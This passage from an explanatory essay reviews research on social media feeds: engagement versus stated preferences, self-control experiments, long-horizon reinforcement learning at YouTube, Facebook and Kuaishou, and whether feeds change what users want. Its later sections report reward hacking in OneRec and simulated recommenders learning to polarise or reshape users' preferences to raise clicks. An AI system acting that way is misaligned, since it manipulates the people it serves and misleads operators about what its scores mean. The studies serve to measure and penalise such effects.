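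Replies may explain it. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes how the researchers examined a day of each user's activity and found that likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched the user's values, while people often replied to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions. But with the 2023 weights, under which a reply counted as much as 27 likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score even if all the other interactions were likes. (X's former head of product said in response that X had since adjusted its handling of replies, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.)

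The explanation fits the scoring formula well, but the study cannot confirm it, because nobody changed the weight on replies to see whether the mismatch shrank. Epstein called the work purely observational, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X*.

Another explanation would also fit much of the data. Infobae reports that the algorithm amplified posts about following rules, social security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. It may have done this for everyone, perhaps because the posts it amplified were common or popular on X that autumn. In that case, anyone who values caring for others more than tradition would show a mismatch, even if the algorithm had learned nothing from that person's angry replies. Democrats had the larger mismatch, and Engadget lists a surplus of right-wing content on X among the possible reasons.

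A clash of values is also weaker evidence of a bad recommendation than a user's own verdict on the post. A conservationist may want to see a senator's proposal to sell off a national park. Under the questionnaire, that post would count against the feed, but in Milli and colleagues' study she could say that she wanted it. The two studies are stronger together because they used different methods on the same platform and both found a gap between what the ranking promoted and what users said they wanted or valued. In Milli and colleagues' audit, however, the gap appeared only for political tweets.

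### When people can restrain themselves in advance

In surveys, people may claim nobler tastes than they have. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song partly avoided this problem in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by giving people a tool to restrict themselves and observing whether they used it.

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits on other apps, starting the next day. A person with perfect self-control has no use for such a limit, because she can stop without it. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but over twelve weeks those who had the tool spent 22 minutes a day (16 percent) less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. As in the two-selves model, what they planned for the next day differed from what they would have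 done without a limit.

Another group earned money for cutting their use over three weeks. They kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Participants did not fully foresee this and were partly unaware of their own self-control problems. These errors matter because Kleinberg and colleagues' result that a feed can never leave a user worse off than no feed assumes that the user correctly predicts her own behavior.

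Using their own economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, a large share but still a minority. The experiment also did not vary how the feed ranked posts. People lose track of time with novels and card games too, and they might have lost some of those 22 minutes to a chronological feed.

### Removing toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from a random group of users on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the control group. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic.

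So toxic content was holding people's attention, and a company that removed it would lose some advertising. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, and that people do not necessarily benefit from the posts they engage with. A company that ran an A/B test of the extension and judged it by time spent would have rejected it, although many users would presumably be glad to have it.

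Using a platform less does not prove that someone is better off. Some people may have left because they found their feeds duller. In engagement data alone, a user who left satisfied after ten minutes looks the same as one who left bored, which is the difficulty the two-selves model describes.

### What personalization gives people

Without a personalized ranking, people would see some other ranking, which may well be worse. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalized rankings with a single bestseller list for everyone. Consumers' gains from personalization were substantial, though some gained much more than others.

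This is good evidence that software which learns from behavior can help people find what they want. It applies only partly to social media, because a purchase, which takes money and usually some thought, is closer to an endorsed preference than a two-second pause over a video is. Milli and colleagues provide better evidence about social media. Their participants preferred the ranked timeline overall, but only slightly. The chronological timeline was also a strong baseline, because each user had chosen the accounts in it. A random selection of Twitter's posts would presumably have done far worse.

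Critics of engagement ranking often propose ranking by what people say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a version of this with 141 people in one experiment and 250 in another. Users set weights on the values they wanted their feed to express, and the software re-ranked posts to match. The resulting feeds fitted users' personal values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. This shows that people can use such controls, but a feed built from someone's stated values is expected to match them, and the match doesn't establish whether the person is better off.

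Milli and colleagues simulated the same idea by selecting, from the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated, the ten that the participant most wanted. The new timelines contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-ranked ones. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about their opponents did not improve detectably.

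There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The analysis was exploratory and had very few tweets to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking. Civil tweets from the other party might have done well if the pool had held more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to like-minded tweets. Stated preferences also do not always favor one's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences rather than engagement reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion.

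Still, endorsed preferences are an imperfect goal. They vary with how someone asks the question, and people may sincerely endorse a feed that makes them more hostile to their neighbors. Anyone who objects to that feed is appealing to society's interests, or to what users would want if they knew more, and not only to what users ask for. Epstein and his co-author Michael Bernstein seem to accept this. They built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the user's stated values, but Epstein told Stanford HAI that it might do little more than echo personal tastes, and Bernstein argued that feeds should help mend social disagreements.

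### Wanting everyone to quit

A person can also feel no conflict about using a platform and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students' answers could determine real payments and deactivations, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

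The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed on. By the usual economic measure, the platforms were worth a good deal to them. But when the researchers asked about a deactivation that would include the other students, the average user would instead pay $28 for it on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

These answers are consistent. A student who quits alone misses the jokes, invitations and gossip because everybody else is still there, but she would miss much less if everybody left. Each student can therefore be right to stay while the others do, even though many of them would prefer that everybody left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. Their students had to guess what a campus without TikTok would be like, and they might find four weeks without it more appealing than a lifetime, but the gap between $59 and −$28 is too large to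 dismiss as noise.

A collective trap and a self-control problem need different solutions. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment could help themselves by setting a time limit, because the conflict was between each person's own preferences. A time limit would not help the students in Bursztyn's study, who may have thought carefully about every minute they spend on TikTok. They need an agreement or a rule that binds all of them.

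For the same reason, the trap gives little support to the proxy claim. If TikTok's ranking perfectly matched what each student wanted to see on reflection, students would have more to lose by leaving on their own, and the trap could become harder to escape. It might exist even without a ranking, as long as everyone's friends were on the same platform. Bursztyn and colleagues have strong evidence that many students would be happier if these platforms did not exist, but this supports only the harm claim.

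## Do feeds plan ahead or only predict the next click?

A feed can change its users even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. Suppose it shows a woman an infuriating post because she is likely to reply, and she comes back angrier the next day. If the feed learns only from her immediate response, training doesn't reward it for her later anger. If it learns from everything she does over the following month, and angry people open the app more often, training will favor posts that make her angry, including some she would scroll past today.

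A myopic system learns only from the response to the next item or page. The alternative is long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which software takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. "Long-horizon" means that the reward covers many later interactions.

### The two objectives

Let s be the user's state, meaning what the system knows about her, such as her viewing history and the time of day. Let r(s, a) be the reward from showing her item a, such as minutes watched. A myopic system picks the item with the highest expected immediate reward:

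choose a to maximize E[r(s, a)]

A long-horizon system instead looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing items, that maximizes the expected total over time:

choose π to maximize E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The later states s₁ and s₂ depend partly on what the system showed earlier, so the system can raise the total by changing the user.

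Suppose a user visits twice. On her first visit, the feed can show a cooking video or the first episode of a series about a murder trial. She would watch the cooking video for five minutes, and then watch five minutes of something else next time. She would watch only three minutes of the trial, but there is an even chance that it hooks her. If it does, she watches for 12 minutes on her next visit, and otherwise for five. (These numbers are invented.)

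| First item | Minutes now | Expected minutes next visit | Total at γ = 0 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Murder trial | 3 | 8.5 | 3 | 10.65 |

The myopic system shows the cooking video. The long-horizon system shows the trial whenever γ is above about 0.57. Neither calculation includes whether she is glad to be hooked. A guitar lesson that bores her at first but starts a lifelong hobby could have the same numbers as the trial.

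Planning ahead can be good for users. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) used simulated users to compare recommenders that planned ahead with one that considered only the user's next response. Those that planned ahead got more engagement and also recommended items of higher average quality. The researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users responded, though, so the result shows only that this can happen.

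### Hours and days ahead at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning model that YouTube was already using in production. It was one of many models that proposed candidate videos to a separate ranking model. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward covered the next 4 to 10 hours. If someone watched a recommended clip for three minutes and then stayed for another forty, the recommendation got credit for some of those forty minutes too. Training could therefore reward a video for keeping a viewer up late, but not for changing her tastes in a way that led her to watch more the next month.

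Chen and colleagues' largest reported gain, 0.85 percent more watch time, came from correcting for the fact that YouTube recommends several videos at once. The old and new versions used the same reward, so the gain does not measure the benefit of looking further ahead. The gains from successive improvements can't be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Another change left watch time flat but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were "indeed getting more enjoyment". They had no direct evidence of enjoyment, and in the two-selves model people also view more items when a feed becomes harder to stop using.

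Training a feed to plan far ahead is difficult because the software learns mostly from recommendations that earlier versions made. Engineers correct for this by weighting each logged recommendation by the ratio of the new version's probability of making it to the old version's. For a whole sequence, they multiply these ratios. If the new version is twice as likely to make each of ten recommendations, the sequence gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a few unusual sequences can dominate the training. Chen and colleagues avoided this by dropping the ratios for later recommendations and accepting a slight bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on their method with a correction that covers several steps.

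In a three-week test on a small share of YouTube users, Ie and colleagues replaced the homepage ranking model's usual estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. The model learned from pairs of consecutive visits. If a user watched a video for 6 minutes, and the model estimated the discounted value of her next visit and everything after it at 20 minutes, it learned to predict 26 minutes for that video. Training on many such pairs adds the value of later visits to the estimates for earlier recommendations.

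Users in the live test had more engaging sessions than those with the ordinary homepage, but Ie and colleagues showed the size of the gain only in a graph. They capped the horizon at "N days" without giving N, and they did not announce a launch. They described the production ranking model they compared theirs with as myopic. So YouTube had one model that looked several hours ahead when proposing videos, and another that chose among those videos by immediate response.

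### Training for return visits

Facebook used long-horizon training to decide which notifications to send. Its earlier software predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions" and combined them in a weighted sum, much as a feed scores posts. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports that this approach missed effects that appeared long after the decision. It also could not measure how much a notification added, since some people would have opened Facebook anyway. The new model estimates the total future reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, then sends it if sending is better by a large enough margin. The reward increases with activity on Facebook and decreases with each notification sent.

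The company replaced the old system with this model for certain types of push notification and reported a significant rise in activity, but didn't say how large it was or give the discount factor. It also deployed another model, trained on several weeks of data, for people who manage Facebook pages. Both models influenced how often people returned to the feed, though neither ranked it.

The clearest case of a long horizon inside a feed is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained software to shorten the time until users came back. If Tᵢ is the gap between a user's i-th session and her next one, the objective is:

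choose π to minimize E[T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …]

Kuaishou's software is trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, so the fourteenth gap between a user's visits counts about half as much as the first. The software chooses videos indirectly, by setting weights on other models' predictions of eight responses to each video, such as watch time, likes and comments. It sets these weights each time a user requests more videos. People choose the weights at X, whereas Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning to adjust them for each user. The training rewards bringing users back sooner, as well as immediate watch time and interactions.

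Kuaishou fully launched the system. After about a hundred days, it had raised app openings by 0.45 percent and daily users by 0.2 percent compared with an older method of searching for good weights. These gains combine several improvements, but a simulation built from Kuaishou's data isolates the effect of looking ahead. With a basic version of the software, users in the simulation came back after an average of 1.96 days when γ was 0.9 and 2.00 days when γ was 0.

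Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects user satisfaction. This is partly supported by the two-selves model, in which the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be a better proxy than minutes watched. But Allcott and colleagues found that people use these apps partly out of habit, which they don't fully foresee. Software that shortens the time between visits may do so by strengthening that habit.

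### Reinforcement learning with a short horizon

Since 2025, companies have also used reinforcement learning to tune generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words. This tuning need not take long-term effects into account. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou trained its recommender, OneRec. The model generates 512 candidate videos for each user in a small sample, and a second model scores each video by the responses it predicts. Each score depends on a single video, so training does not reward OneRec for preparing a user for later ones. Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5 percent of traffic in its main feeds, and switched over completely only in its service for local businesses.

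*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds a reward based on how long people play each video, compared with other videos of similar length. The reward is immediate, but Kuaishou's engineers had later use in mind. They chose playing time because it is plentiful and closely correlated with time in the app and retention over seven days.

Later systems have also gone into use or live testing:

- The shopping site JD fully deployed *GenRec* (2026) on its homepage after testing it on 10 percent of traffic, where it raised clicks and purchases.
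- Tencent tested *UniVA* (2026) for five days on 20 percent of the traffic for advertising in WeChat Channels, and judged it by sales.
- Kuaishou tested *HGenPush* (2026) on notifications. Its reward uses fixed points for each video, such as 2 for a proper viewing and −10 for a report.

Feeds still use short-term rewards partly because they are easier to learn from. In a two-week test on Kuaishou's live streams, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) used clicks to guide recommendations because clicks were more plentiful and stable than follows or gifts.

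Even a reward for one video at a time can go wrong. When OneRec's engineers trained it on its own latest output, its reward score rose by 5.6 percent but time in the app rose by only 0.04 percent. They blamed a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score without achieving what the score stood for. Without a filter, OneRec also showed more videos from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips, so the engineers cut the reward for those videos whenever their share grew too large. The engineers went through the first three of Christiano's five steps on a small scale when they optimized a proxy, saw it diverge from their goal and repaired it. That goal was the company's, and not necessarily the users'.

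### How selection can reward changing users

A company can train every model myopically and still end up with one that benefits from changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains how. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. A myopic learner does not pursue the second option, because the benefit comes only later. But if an outer process compares several learners after a while and keeps the best, those that happened to make their users easier to predict are more likely to be kept.

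Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should therefore always defect and lose half a point per round, although it would break even by always cooperating.

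The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but those that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so the process copied them. Learners often cooperated under population-based training, especially in large populations, and almost never did without it. For a feed, cooperating would mean giving up a click now to have a more profitable user later.

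Even without an outer process, a standard algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with the discount factor γ set to 0. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so the benefit of having cooperated before wrongly raised its estimate of the value of cooperating now. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee a myopic system.

The third experiment was a simulated news recommender. Showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and how often readers came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommenders better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. At equal accuracy, the selected recommenders caused more change than the others above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. This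 suggests that a recommender must predict well before selection can lead it to exploit the incentive, though one small simulation can't show that real systems become more manipulative as they improve.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

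The simulated readers were programmed to change, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would. It does show that selection can amplify whatever influence a recommender has. A company's A/B tests also select among systems, but more weakly, because staff compare only a few versions at a time. A two-week test also can't detect a benefit that takes three months to appear.

### How myopic are feeds now?

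Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practical recommenders mostly predict immediate responses. Much of the later public evidence supports this for models that score individual posts and videos. The formula that X published in August 2026 adds up predicted responses to a single post, and OneRec's reward scores one video at a time.

Companies have built systems around these models that optimize for longer-term outcomes. At Kuaishou, myopic models score the videos, but software trained to bring users back sets the weights that combine those scores. Pinterest researchers describe a different approach in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). They combine several early signals of long-term use, because they found no single signal that fully captures long-term value. On Pinterest, saves and downloads are especially informative. Many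 parts of a feed are therefore myopic, but calling the whole feed myopic can be misleading.

Outsiders can't tell how common long horizons have become. Companies choose which systems to write papers about, and they tend to choose the ones that worked. The papers also don't establish which systems are in use today, because a company may have later launched a system it had only tested, or replaced one it had launched.

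Knowing how far ahead a feed plans would not settle whether it manipulates its users. YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou reported their gains as increases in use. Kuaishou's 0.45 percent rise in app openings could come from better videos, stronger habits or changed tastes, and telling these apart requires evidence about the users.

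## Do feeds change what people want?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a feed built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing its users as well as by learning their tastes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not simply to show people what they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, trace their work to another passage, where Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind.

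A feed can get more clicks from users whose preferences are easier to predict. Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of left-wing posts and 30 percent of right-wing posts, so the feed gets 30 clicks per hundred posts whichever it shows. A year later, she clicks on 55 percent of left-wing posts and 5 percent of right-wing ones. Her average click rate across the two kinds is still 30 percent, but a feed that shows her only left-wing posts now gets 55 clicks per hundred.

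*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Russell's claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asks for evidence. That evidence has to show that a feed has an incentive to change its users, that it is able to, and that it has done so. A feed has the incentive if changing its users would raise its measured success. It has the ability if its recommendations can change users and its training can discover which recommendations do. A feed with both may still not have changed anyone, so the outcome needs separate evidence.

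The easiest part to establish is that training can give a feed an incentive to change what people want. Long-horizon training rewards a feed for the clicks that a changed user will provide later, and Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among myopic models, which are trained only on immediate results, can create the same incentive. But extreme recommendations are not evidence that a feed is acting on this incentive. An infuriating post may get a click today, so a myopic feed would show it even if it never changed anyone's views.

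### Polarizing simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use a causal diagram to trace the incentive. A recommendation can affect a user's interests, which affect what the user clicks on later, and those clicks are the system's reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its reward this way. The system "exploits" tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations didn't affect people's interests.

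In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. One of the five users, labeled "strong left", initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Each time she is shown a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75 percent. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts, while the centrist's click rates don't change.

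The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts to identify the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which left-wing users rarely clicked on, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use the strategy on the centrist user. It also used the strategy on users it had not been trained on.

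Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1 (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing posts first would get only 0.7 clicks, but would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the maximum. The remaining 23 left-wing posts would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. If right-wing posts had no effect on her, showing seven of them would lose about two clicks.

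The result therefore depends on the assumption that people react against opposing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research in which exposure to such views increased polarization, but say their version of the effect is greatly simplified. The users in their model also never calm down. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who can cut back on recommended content and drift back to their original opinions. If the strong-left user's anger faded within a few posts, the recommender would no longer benefit from polarizing her.

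Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends posts at random for the first third of the session, then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a safer one would have done about as well. But the alternative is not entirely harmless, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, so their simulation is better evidence of which strategies earn the most reward than of what a commercial system would learn to do.

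### Estimating changes before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users before a company launches it. Russell is one of the co-authors. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
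2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences from those choices, and to predict how the preferences will change.
3. Run the model forward with the new recommender, simulating an offer, a choice and the next offer many times over.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers have some reason to trust.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for safe shifts. The cruder one is no change at all from a person's starting preferences. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, which they define as the changes that would happen if the person used a recommender that chose at random. They measure the distance from a baseline by asking how much less the chosen items would appeal to someone with the baseline preferences:

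distance = Σₜ E[value of the chosen item under current preferences − its value under safe preferences]

They then penalize the recommender for this distance. In practice, they reward it for recommending items that suit the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The table gives each recommender's scores on these three measures with simulated users.

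| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items users chose were worth nothing by their starting preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it was 30 percent in their simulation.

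The simulated users have preferences that lie on a circle. They tend to adopt whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the present one. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random in one region of the circle and much less random in another. Users drifted toward the first region when recommendations were random, but the long-horizon recommender drove them to the second, where their choices were most predictable. Russell's premises, that some preferences are more predictable and that a feed can move people toward them, are therefore built into the simulation. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ.

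Their estimation method depends less on these choices. When they trained recommenders on the users the model inferred instead of the true simulated ones, the three scores still totaled 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. A company could apply the method to its own records, though it would need to know roughly how preferences lead to choices. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulated users don't have.

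### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

Most field research on this question concerns YouTube, because critics claimed that its recommendations led viewers step by step toward extremism. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) assessed 1,187 studies and kept 23. Fourteen implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results, and two did not implicate it. But this count gives weak and strong study designs equal weight, and the reviewers warned that researchers' models might not reflect how YouTube works.

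Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts, known as sock puppets, for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each, and then followed a trail of up to 20 recommendations. For accounts trained on very right-wing videos, the first homepage recommendation was also very right-wing 65.5 percent of the time. For accounts trained on very left-wing videos, it was also very left-wing 58 percent of the time.

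The recommendations became only slightly more extreme along the trail. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average congenial video moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones. Channels that earlier researchers had labeled extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic made up a growing share of recommendations, but never more than 2.5 percent. About a third of accounts still encountered at least one of these channels.

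Audits disagree about which way YouTube leans. Haroon and colleagues' centrist accounts got a right-wing or very right-wing first recommendation 44 percent of the time. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) bases its conclusion on tests with six political personas.

A sock puppet account can show what YouTube recommends, but not what a real viewer would have watched without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what people actually watched with what bots watched by following recommendations. It uses the viewing histories of 125 real people, including many of the heaviest viewers of far-right videos in a large American panel. For each person, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the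 history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the top sidebar recommendation, one took a random sidebar recommendation, and one took a random homepage recommendation.

On average, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and largest for heavy far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history. Co-author Manoel Ribeiro concluded that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

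This is good evidence that viewers' own choices explained most extreme viewing in 2021 and 2022, but it doesn't show where those choices came from. A bot has no opinions to change, and the real viewers may have acquired some of their tastes from recommendations they saw years earlier. YouTube also substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, so later audits can't show that the older system was harmless. Studies that followed real viewers for many months provide some of the missing evidence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite panel research in which viewing of radical content did not rise over time on average, and closely matched what people looked at outside YouTube.

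### Filter bubbles and real opinions

Experiments on people can test whether recommendations change opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four, with 8,883 participants in total, for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations drawn from YouTube's own.

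In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey and a week later watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. In one version, most of the recommendations shared the slant of the current video, as in a filter bubble. In the other, half shared it and half opposed it. Participants then answered a second survey. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes.

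The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The choice of first video did affect political moderates, so the surveys could detect at least some changes. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), lists an unrestricted research grant from Meta among its funding, though Meta does not own YouTube and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

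The result is strong evidence against the idea that an evening of one-sided videos radicalizes most viewers. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where posts from the opposing side polarize people, because Liu and colleagues compared a feed with more like-minded videos to one with more opposing videos. If both kinds of video polarized people equally, the experiment would find no difference.

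Experiments that vary the political slant of a feed may also be varying the wrong thing. Commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on an experiment run on the platform X, one expert argued that changing which ideological content people see often does little, while interventions that target animosity have a measurable effect.

### Slow changes and missing comparisons

Effects too small to detect in one session could add up over many. With two groups of about 4,400 people, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' individual comparisons used smaller groups, so they could reliably detect only larger effects. They would almost certainly miss a shift in opinion of 0.005 standard deviations per session, yet a hundred such shifts could add up to half a standard deviation. If half of the accumulated change faded before each new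 session, however, the total would never exceed 0.01, and a one-session experiment can't distinguish these cases.

Examples from companies' own tests, collected in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), suggest that some effects do build up. When YouTube made its homepage recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect was still growing in an experiment that ran for more than four months. At the music service Pandora, changing the number of advertisements could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. Practitioners still struggled to find a better guide to long-term effects than short-term results, though often they only wanted to know whether an effect would be positive or negative.

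These experiments measured behavior, which can change permanently even if what people want does not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute much of this to the recommender, which had learned from people's behavior during the campaign and changed their feeds accordingly. Someone who saw only the lasting rise might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes. A similar problem arises when the ranking leads people to follow new accounts, because those accounts stay in their feeds after they switch the ranking off.

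Even a perfect record of people's behavior would leave their preferences partly hidden. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they would respond differently to an article about the national government. If Alice later spends her evenings watching political videos, she may already have had that interest, or the feed may have created it.

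People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to feeds, such as ageing, moving house or living through an election. To isolate a feed's effect on one person, researchers would need to know what that person would have wanted with a different feed, which nobody can observe. Random assignment lets them estimate the average effect on a group, but only for as long as the experiment lasts. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between field studies, which observe real people but only briefly, and simulations, which can run for any length of time but depend on assumptions about people.

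None of these YouTube studies tests Russell's claim directly, because they measure extremism or opinions rather than predictability. Even if a platform's users were found to have become more predictable, the reason might be that the unpredictable ones had left. A direct test would randomly assign new users to a myopic or a long-horizon feed for a year, then show everyone the same random selection of posts and compare how accurately a model could predict each group's clicks. It would also have to track the users who quit. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. The later experiments narrow the range of plausible short-term effects on political opinions, but they do not measure that influence.

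### Which changes count as manipulation?

Friends, schools and novels also change what people want, and most people are glad of it. Anyone who calls a feed manipulative therefore needs some way to tell bad changes from good ones.

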